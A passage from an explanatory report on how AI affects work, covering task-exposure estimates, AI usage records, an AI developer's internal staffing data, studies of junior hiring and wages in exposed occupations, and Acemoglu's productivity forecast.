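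By Eloundou and colleagues' method, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including planning treatment and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16 percent of the therapist's time. Weighting by time lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones, because their exposed tasks, such as analysis and writing, tend to take longer. It also moves 11 occupations out of the top 25, with analytical jobs taking the place of clerical ones. This matters to an employer deciding where to use AI, because speeding up a task that takes up little of the workday doesn't save much time.

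### Simulating the worker step by step

With a rubric, the annotator gives a task one overall rating without having to work out how anyone does it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes EconEvals, a set of measures from Stanford that includes a more detailed method. A language model plays a worker with a particular job title, employer and level of experience, and lists the steps of a task and the minutes each takes. It then receives a request that such a worker might send to a chatbot, and a chatbot's actual answer, and estimates how many minutes the chatbot would save at each step. The researchers run the simulation three times and take the median saving.

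One example is a programming task with eight steps. The chatbot saves 25 of the 60 minutes needed to draw the workflow diagram and 25 of the 45 minutes needed to outline the core algorithm, but only 8 of the 25 minutes spent discussing the design with colleagues. Across all eight steps, it saves 115 of 290 minutes, or 40 percent, before the researchers remove steps that belong to other tasks.

Listing the steps of a task can greatly change the estimated time savings. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, a rubric gave savings of 80 to 100 percent. The simulation gave at most 25 percent, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's telephone or waiting list cannot call people when a table becomes free.

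Wan and colleagues compared the simulation with the rubric on 857 occupations, counting a task as exposed if a language model could save at least a quarter of the time it takes. At least half of the tasks were exposed in 46.6 percent of occupations according to the simulation, and in 68.7 percent according to the rubric. Both methods gave higher exposure to occupations that rely heavily on reading and writing. Their results differed more for savings of at least half the time. The rubric showed these savings concentrated in occupations that involve programming, but the simulation showed hardly any such pattern.

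When savings were below a quarter, the most common reason was that the task involved physical work. Other reasons included live conversation and real-time monitoring. Apart from such built-in limits of a chatbot, the main obstacles were private data and proprietary systems. An accountant may be forbidden to paste a client's payroll into a chatbot, or may keep the figures in a program that the chatbot cannot open. A firm could remove either obstacle without a better model, by buying a version of the chatbot with suitable privacy terms or connecting the chatbot to the accounting program.

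The simulated worker is a language model, so nobody timed a real person doing the steps, and a plausible list of steps may leave out details specific to a particular workplace. Wan and colleagues also studied only chatbots. An agent that can open files and operate software avoids some of the obstacles they found, so their estimate is probably too low for work that suits today's agents.

### How a conversation becomes a usage record

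The most detailed public record of use is the Anthropic Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million transcripts from its API, through which a company's own software sends requests to the model. The transcripts were anonymised and dated from November 2025. Claude matches a conversation to an O*NET task and then classifies how the person and the model worked together:

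| Pattern | Accounting example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user asks for a payment reminder and takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user reports error messages until a formula works | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude revise a report together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks Claude to explain a tax rule | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check finished work | Augmentation |

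In the January edition, 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations counted as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. Automation is much more common on the API, where Anthropic put it at 77 percent in September 2025. Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* reports that in the June 2026 edition, augmentation was more common than automation for tasks from higher-paid occupations.

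"Automation" in the index can include work that a person has to correct. An accountant who asks for a letter, copies it into a document and rewrites half of it leaves a transcript that looks like automation. The feedback loop also counts, although a person has to test the formula and report what went wrong. With API transcripts, too, someone at the company may check every result before it goes to a customer. The 45 and 77 percent therefore measure how often people hand a task over, not how often the work is good enough to use unchanged.

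Anthropic has tried to measure how often Claude succeeds, again by having Claude judge the transcripts. The Decoder reports that API requests succeeded about 60 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person under an hour, and about 45 percent of the time on tasks of more than five hours. The success rate fell to 50 percent at a task length of 3.5 hours on the API and an estimated 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic attributes the difference to users correcting Claude during a conversation. If so, the API figure is closer to what the model did unaided. Both figures reflect what people chose to delegate, and a full year of new models has come out since.

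The June edition reports that almost 93 percent of conversations produce a tangible output. But that includes explanations as well as documents and programs, so the figure is mainly evidence that Claude rarely fails to produce anything. In the same edition's survey of 9,700 users, more than 35 percent expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year, though Claude users probably expect more of AI than other workers do.

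### How much of the catalogue people use AI for

Wan and colleagues calculated that the January edition published usage figures for 17.2 percent of O*NET tasks. Anthropic leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations and fewer than 5 users, so some of the other tasks also had a little use. Coverage looks broader by occupation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that in 49 percent of occupations, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. The figure was 36 percent in the first edition, a year earlier. Some increase was likely because the 49 percent figure counts a task if it appeared in any edition so far.

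Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. According to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*, the ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of Claude.ai conversations and almost a third of API traffic, and much of this was writing or changing code. The use of agents was even more concentrated. The Decoder reports that software engineering dominated agent use in data up to January 2026, and other sectors accounted for very little of it.

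Besides the models' skill at code, software engineers had the advantage that they already worked in text files an agent could open, had automatic tests, and could build the missing connections themselves. So heavy use of coding agents is good evidence that they are useful for coding, but light use of agents in other fields is weaker evidence that the models can't do the work.

Peter McCrory, who heads Anthropic's economics team, wrote in August that AI did not systematically handle all the tasks of any job. He also wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) that one in five American companies used AI in at least one part of their business, and two in five did in the information sector. Many of the tasks missing from records of AI use may therefore belong to companies that had not started using it.

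### What ChatGPT and Copilot users do

Records from other developers look different. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. By June 2025, over 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. Writing made up about 40 percent of the work messages, and about two thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. Programming made up only 4.2 percent of all messages. Anyone who relied on Claude's records alone would therefore overestimate how much of AI use is programming and underestimate how much is ordinary correspondence.

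The study covers only consumer accounts, so it misses many of the people whose employers pay for ChatGPT. It also leaves out API use, which is where automation is most common on Claude.

Matching conversations to tasks can confuse what the user is doing with what the AI is doing. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, classified the two separately in 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot. When someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is repairing equipment but the AI is giving instructions. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap at all. If the printer conversation is recorded as repair work, the record is evidence that AI helped someone with a repair, but not that AI can do repairs itself.

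The Copilot data are two years old and do not include the version of Copilot built into Word and Excel, where much office work happens. None of these records covers the use of models that companies run on their own computers. They also don't show what happens to the output after the conversation, so they can't replace trials and blind comparisons.

### Why recorded use is so far below the estimates

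*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with Anthropic's usage records in a measure called observed exposure. According to Anthropic, the ratings imply that language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative occupations. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that observed use covered only around a third of computer and mathematical tasks. xskill's *Labor market impacts of AI*, a Russian-language summary of the study, gives the figure as 33 percent, with 75 percent for programmers and 67 percent for data-entry workers.

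The other 61 points are not necessarily work AI could already do. Anthropic's chart labels the higher figure as tasks that language models could theoretically "perform", but Eloundou and colleagues' annotators judged only whether the models could halve the time a task takes. In the lower figure, Massenkoff and McCrory give automated use more weight than augmentation, in which a person takes part. If augmentation counted half, for instance, an occupation that used Claude this way for every task would score 50 percent. The lower figure also covers only Claude, so tasks for which programmers prefer another company's model count as unused.

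Wan and colleagues found a similar gap with their stricter estimate. Of the 7,159 tasks on which they predicted time savings of at least a quarter, 5,681 (79.4 percent) had little or no recorded use on Claude.ai. In one of these tasks, online merchants calculate revenue and expenses, and a chatbot could write spreadsheet formulas and match bank statements to payment records. In another, architects administer construction contracts.

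The cut-off for "little use" accounts for some of this gap. A task reaches the cut-off only if it makes up at least 0.0025 percent of Claude.ai's work traffic, or one conversation in 40,000. Suppose all of the roughly 160 million US workers used Claude equally often, and people in each occupation divided their use evenly among 20 tasks. An occupation's tasks would reach the cut-off only if it had at least 80,000 workers. Many O*NET occupations are smaller than that, so their tasks would count as barely used even though their workers used Claude as much as everyone else.

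People also use Claude for tasks with low predicted savings. Of the 2,017 tasks with enough recorded use to pass the usage threshold, 539 had predicted savings of less than a quarter. People may be using Claude for only a small part of those tasks, or to improve the work rather than speed it up, or the simulation may be wrong about them. The other 73 percent had predicted savings of at least a quarter, so the estimate identifies useful tasks fairly well.

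A real gap probably remains after these corrections, since privacy rules and unconnected software do keep people from using capable models. Giving people access may not be enough to close it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise roles and workplaces. They also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that tried AI and gave it up.

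### A company with few obstacles to use

If private data and unconnected systems are the main obstacles, use should be highest at a company that builds the model and can connect it to all its own data and systems. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied such a company from the inside in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Anthropic reported these figures about itself. It profits if other companies believe them, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published them. Two of the four authors are Anthropic economists. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the other two are from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the software company Atlassian.

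In March 2026, the combined working hours of Anthropic's agents passed those of its employees for the first time, according to a passage of the study quoted in Business Today. By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

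Hours are a poor measure of how much work agents do. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something useless. In interactive sessions, agents also spend about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to give instructions or check a result. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents are active for only about 1.2 hours. The finding is more informative about people, because an employee with several agents cannot answer them all at once.

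Employees don't have enough time to check the results properly. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Financial Express reports that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week. Employees must therefore leave much of the output unread or have other agents check it. Some of this work is automated if it is good enough, but leaving it unread provides no evidence that it is.

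Employees have responded by devoting a larger share of their AI use to what the study calls meta-work, such as writing standing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and having agents review one another. Meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, so the need to coordinate with colleagues had not fallen.

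Output per person rose in every department for which Financial Express gives figures, but by very different amounts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, contracts per legal employee 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold and invoices per accounts-payable employee 1.4-fold. The company tripled in size within a year, so some people would have had more invoices to process even without AI. Commits can also multiply while finished software increases much less, as Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub.

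There is a better comparison for engineers. The researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet adopted them, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. They also compared agent-written and hand-written code by the same employee in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed similar shares of both within 90 days. The researchers acknowledge that adopters may already have been more productive or had larger projects, and that more code does not necessarily mean better code or more value to the business.

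At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. The number of junior jobs may still have grown. If a department grew from 100 people to 300 while its junior share fell from 21 to 14 percent, it would go from 21 juniors to 42. But AI does seem to have played a part, since about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in April that they were hiring less because of it. These managers' accounts of their own decisions are more direct evidence than the timing alone, though managers at an AI company may be quick to give AI as the reason. According to the study, other employers also could not copy many of Anthropic's practices.

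The table compares estimates with recorded use for the types of task where both are available. The estimates for computing and office work follow Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, and the others come from EconEvals. The usage figures are for Claude, except the one for writing, which comes from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Because the measures differ from row to row, the table can indicate where the large gaps are but not their exact size.

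| Type of task | Estimated exposure | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical work | 94% of tasks | About 33% of tasks; 75% for programmers |
| Office and administrative work | 90% of tasks | 67% of tasks for data-entry workers, one of the most exposed occupations |
| Drafting reports and emails | Among the largest time savings | About 40% of work messages, counting all writing |
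| Calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses | At least 25% of the time saved | Little or none |
| Administering construction contracts | At least 25% of the time saved | Little or none |
| Hands-on work such as cooking and car repair | Usually under 25% of the time saved | No meaningful use |
| All tasks with predicted savings of at least 25% | 7,159 tasks | 1,478 of them, or 21%, above the cut-off |

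## Employment, hiring and pay in exposed occupations

If AI does part of an occupation's work, employers may need fewer people or pay them less. Economists have looked for both effects, mostly by comparing occupations with high and low exposure before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no mass loss of jobs, but several studies find that young people have found it harder to enter exposed occupations. Economists mainly disagree about how much of that difficulty AI has caused.

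### How economists look for an effect

The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If employment falls by 3 percent among accounting clerks and grows by 5 percent among electricians, the estimated effect of AI is minus 8 percentage points. The estimate is right only if employment in both occupations would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

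There are good reasons to doubt that for 2022. US interest rates began to rise in March. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A change in US tax law stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. Many office workers, whose jobs are the most exposed to AI, had started working from home. Some new graduates had also missed part of their education.

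Comparing age groups within an occupation deals with some of this. If higher interest rates reduce a bank's need for clerks, its experienced clerks should be affected too. But a hiring freeze, whatever its cause, hurts people looking for a first job most.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of US firms. The paper sorts occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

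Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so exposed jobs did not disappear in general. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, from an index of 100 to about 89, while in the other three groups it rose from 100 to about 110. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 = 0.81). Both the 11 percent fall and the 19 percent gap are in circulation, and both are correct.

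The 11 percent is therefore the actual decline, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. Some of that growth may come from young people who couldn't get an office job and took other work. Each of them widens the gap twice, by making one group smaller and the other larger.

Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and 16 percent, using a model that adjusts for what happened at each firm. By the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points, to 19 percent. Comparing the current figure with the earlier 13 percent would overstate the increase as six points, because the two figures come from different methods.

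Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. A cut in hiring quickly shrinks this age group because everyone in it grows too old for it within four years. Such a cut would take far longer to affect the number of 45-year-olds.

The decline appears mainly in occupations where, according to the Anthropic Economic Index, people tend to delegate whole tasks to Claude. For each standard deviation increase in such use, employment growth was about 10 points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with almost no effect for those over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the decline. But the index's measure of automation can include work that people had to correct.

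The study also provides some evidence on premise 1, that human records contain much of what workers know. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. This is what one would expect if models had learned mainly what people write down. But the researchers measured formal knowledge largely by the education a job requires, and the pattern for young workers is no longer significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

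### How well the Stanford result holds up

The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the estimate also accounts for | Most exposed group relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
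| All three | −8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the patterns in the study's first version were probably not early signs of AI's effects, and suggested interest rates as one alternative explanation. Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the result. However, the interest-rate measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, which suggests that over-hiring in technology is not the whole explanation.

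Accounting for education halves the gap from 18 points to 9, but it is unclear which estimate is better. The lower one is better if something unrelated to AI hurt graduate occupations, and the higher one if AI hurt them because it has learned what universities teach.

Some of the decline also looks like the end of a boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations in the first months of the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were roughly back to their position of 2018 and 2019. They have lost another 17 points since then, which the end of the boom does not easily explain.

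The effect may not be as large across the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) but differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the bureau changed how it weights survey responses. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found similar jobs at small firms.

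The fall was steepest in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce, at about 19 percent for the most exposed young workers. Those states probably also have more technology firms and remote jobs, so this pattern does little to separate the explanations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their summary of the update, says that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

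### Remote work as the rival explanation

Beginners are harder to supervise and train when people work from home, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced staff instead. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared remote work with AI as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They first examined AI exposure and remote work separately. For each, the junior share of new hires was predicted to fall by about five percentage points more by 2025 in occupations well above average on that measure than in those well below. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

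The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis in which AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers, while remote work did appear to matter. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask in which new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but AI exposure had no consistent negative effect.

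The two causes are hard to separate because they affect largely the same jobs. The rank correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.77. When a statistical model includes two overlapping causes, it tends to attribute the effects of both to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the measurement error in AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But they simulated random errors, and the exposure ratings could be systematically wrong because they date from before AI agents.

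Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and judged seniority partly by position, while the payroll study used age. In the payroll data, young people also fared worse in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as receptionist, bank teller and bookkeeping clerk, where remote work is an unlikely explanation.

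Lambert and Schindler limit their claim to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on other outcomes. Deming suggests that remote work may have made junior jobs easier for AI to do by splitting them into routine tasks that people do entirely on a computer. If he is right, a firm could have stopped hiring juniors in 2022 because of remote work, and AI could give it less reason to start again in 2026.

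### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

Exposure ratings apply to everyone in an occupation, including people whose employers have never used AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead uses a survey that asked 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, customer support specialists and software developers. The paper links the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

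Workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't. The data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on either measure, while the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the limit at 1 percent. A much larger effect would have been surprising, because that version estimated average time savings of only 3 percent.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been steeper at the workplaces that encouraged them.

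This is strong evidence against direct replacement by the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't rule out that firms lose work because their customers use AI. If a company starts drafting its own press releases with a chatbot, the agency that used to write them needs fewer people, whether or not the agency uses AI itself. The data also end before agents became common at work.

Work did change at these workplaces. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output. Among all users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

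### Unemployment and pay among new graduates

In the US, unemployment among recent graduates was still only a little over 5 percent according to Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026), though the gap between their rate and that of graduates of all ages seems to be widening. The Economic Policy Institute reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not the cause. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* says that recent graduates' position in the job market had been worsening relative to other workers' for years before many firms used AI. Only 3.7 percent of firms reported using it in September 2023.

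These are good reasons not to blame AI for the whole rise. A smaller effect is still possible, because young people without degrees also work in exposed jobs, and the Stanford study found a clear gap between more and less exposed occupations even among those that employ few graduates. Unemployment figures also don't include law graduates who end up working in cafés, because they have jobs.

A Swedish study from September 2026 groups people by their degree, so it still counts graduates who work in other fields. According to Dagens PS's *Lista*, Uppsala University and the government agency Tillväxtanalys found that new graduates with AI-exposed degrees have had more difficulty getting established, and that their earnings have developed less well than other people's. The article doesn't give the size of either effect. One of the researchers, Leo Sokolow Romin, noted that these degrees often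 led to fairly high incomes before generative AI, so part of the change could be a return to normal. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) applies a similar design to the US. It rates each degree subject by the jobs its graduates used to take, so AI can't change the rating as it can change a person's occupation.

### Whether pay has fallen in exposed jobs

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July paper from the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations and uses records of Claude use rather than exposure ratings. It found that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 in the most exposed occupations than in others, with no detectable effect on employment. September news reports that AI was holding down American wages relied on this paper.

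According to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026), only 11 occupations met the threshold for high exposure, which Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considered too few for a convincing result. He also objected, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), that programmers could appear to have lost even if their own pay hadn't changed. If AI makes software cheaper and a firm spends the savings on other staff, those people's pay may rise relative to programmers' pay.

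*AI is not causing widespread job losses but it is slowing pay*, in the Financial Express, gives the paper's results by income group, including a 10.7 percent fall for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. These results are even weaker, because each quarter would contain only about three of the 11 occupations if they were spread evenly.

By contrast, the Dallas Fed found no relation between exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. It also reported that average weekly wages in computer systems design had risen 16.7 percent since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. The job site Indeed, cited in Vesti.bg's *AI може да не е взел работата ви, но е повлиял на*, found that advertised pay had risen about 46 percent since 2021 in the most exposed occupations and 25 percent in the least exposed.

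Averages like these can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has ten senior employees on $120,000 and ten juniors on $60,000, an average of $90,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced this problem by separating people who stayed in their jobs from new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young people's starting pay had no clear relation to exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, but so far there is little evidence that AI has affected pay in general.

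### Translators, writers, support agents and programmers

Language models produce text, so occupations whose main product is text should be affected early.

The best causal evidence on translators' jobs concerns an older tool, Google Translate. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared US areas where its use grew by different amounts. For each extra percentage point of use, translator employment grew about 0.7 points less. The paper estimated that the US had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 than it would have had otherwise. Comparing areas over the same period removes the effect of national causes such as interest rates, but the areas may have differed in other ways. Dagens PS cites a November 2025 report that the volume of translation work and fees in Sweden were both under pressure, but gives no figures.

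Freelance writing provides the clearest link to ChatGPT itself. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in fields such as copyediting and proofreading got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, compared with freelancers in less affected fields. Those with a good record of past work fared no better. The study also found similar losses among designers after the release of image generators. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted new advertisements on a large freelance site and found that within about eight months, those for writing fell by around 30 percent relative to those for work that depends on manual skills. Clients can stop buying freelance articles within days, so these effects appeared before slower changes could explain them. Neither study shows whether clients moved the work in-house or bought it elsewhere, and both cover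 only the first months of ChatGPT.

A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), using the ADP data, reports that employment of customer support agents fell among young workers but stayed stable or grew among older ones. AI is a plausible cause. An AI assistant helped one company's agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour, and with a similar gain, a firm could handle the same number of issues in 13 percent fewer hours. But the assistant helped novices most, which should make employers more eager to hire them. Chatbots may now handle the simple questions companies used to give beginners, but the employment data can't show that.

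Programmers have the largest reported job losses. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that US programmer employment fell 27.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, while software developer employment fell only 0.3 percent. In official statistics, programmers mainly write code to someone else's specification, while developers also design the software. The difference fits the evidence that AI is better at well-defined coding than at deciding what to build. However, programming in this narrow sense was shrinking long before ChatGPT, and employers may simply have changed job titles. Financial Express reports that programmers' real wages fell 6.1 percent between 2022 and 2024.

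Young developers did worse than developers overall. The first version of the Stanford study, published in 2025, found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Over-hiring, higher interest rates and the tax change particularly affected software companies. Programming is the occupation where AI use is heaviest, but also where the effect of AI is hardest to separate from other causes.

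### When employers say AI caused the layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs in the US, recorded about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, less than 5 percent of the year's total. Employers' attributions are weaker evidence than payroll comparisons because nobody can see what the employer would have done without AI.

Employers also have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI when it isn't the cause. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. A company that cites AI may also be cutting jobs to pay for computing power, or because it expects software to take over the work later. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs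 had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again.

Announcements can also understate the effect, since a firm that leaves junior posts unfilled has nothing to announce. Some managers at Anthropic, for example, said they were hiring less because of AI. Unemployment insurance claims are a better source on layoffs because people file them whatever their employer says in public. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in AI-exposed jobs.

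### From jobs back to tasks

Employment records count people by occupation and don't show which tasks they do. An occupation can therefore grow while machines take over part of its work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that ten years earlier the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, some of which automate particular tasks, yet there is a shortage of radiologists.

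Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. According to 凤凰网科技, Autor and Thompson found that over 40 years the number of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent while their pay rose by 39 percent, and the number of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their pay fell by 13 percent. Computers took over tasks in both occupations, but no one could tell which tasks from the job totals alone.

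Employment in the most exposed group rose by 4 percent at ADP's clients, which would be very unlikely if AI had already automated most of the work in exposed occupations and demand for that work had not grown to match. The decline in junior hiring is a reason to look first at the tasks that firms used to give beginners, such as first drafts and simple customer queries. To find out whether AI now does those tasks, researchers would need to record a firm's tasks, AI use and hiring together. The Danish survey comes closest, but it stops at the end of 2024.

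## Economic models and forecasts of how much work will be automated

Employment records cover only the last few years, and for most of that time workers used chatbots, not agents. To forecast how much work AI will take over, economists have to make assumptions about how machines and people combine. Published forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to an economy in which almost no income goes to workers. Like Autor, Levy and Murnane, the economists at both extremes start from a set of tasks that either people or machines can do, so their forecasts differ because of a few further assumptions.

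### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and capital, within ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to estimate that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their contribution to GDP. He estimated that 23 percent of those tasks would be profitable to automate, based on a study of when computer vision is cheaper than a worker. He then averaged the results of trials such as Noy and Zhang's to estimate a 27 percent saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by 14.4 percent.

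0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

With these inputs, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks and raises productivity by 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 percent because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains would have to come from harder ones.

Some later estimates of exposure are much higher. When Mertens and colleagues chose tasks for their study, GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time on 63 percent of them. With that figure, the calculation becomes

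0.63 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.021

Under the new estimate, Acemoglu's projected gain triples to 2.1 percent. This probably overstates the effect, since AI won't cut labour costs by 27 percent on a task where it barely saves a tenth of the time. But even if every task in the economy were exposed, the gain would be only 3.3 percent, so low exposure is not what keeps Acemoglu's result small.

The other two inputs are also uncertain. A vision system often has to be built for one firm's particular job, while the same language model can serve thousands of firms, so 23 percent may be too low for language models. If 80 percent of the exposed tasks were profitable and nothing else changed, the gain would be 2.3 percent. The 27 percent comes from trials in which people worked with AI, so it measures augmentation. If AI automated the tasks instead and cut their labour costs by 90 percent, the gain would be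 2.2 percent.

Each of these changes alone leaves the result between 2 and 3 percent. All three together raise it to about 24 percent, although the formula is accurate only for small changes. Acemoglu's conclusion therefore holds if any one input is badly wrong, but not if all three are. A better AI model could well change all three at once, because it could do more tasks, more cheaply and with less help. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his framework with different inputs in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his.

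### When every step has to be right

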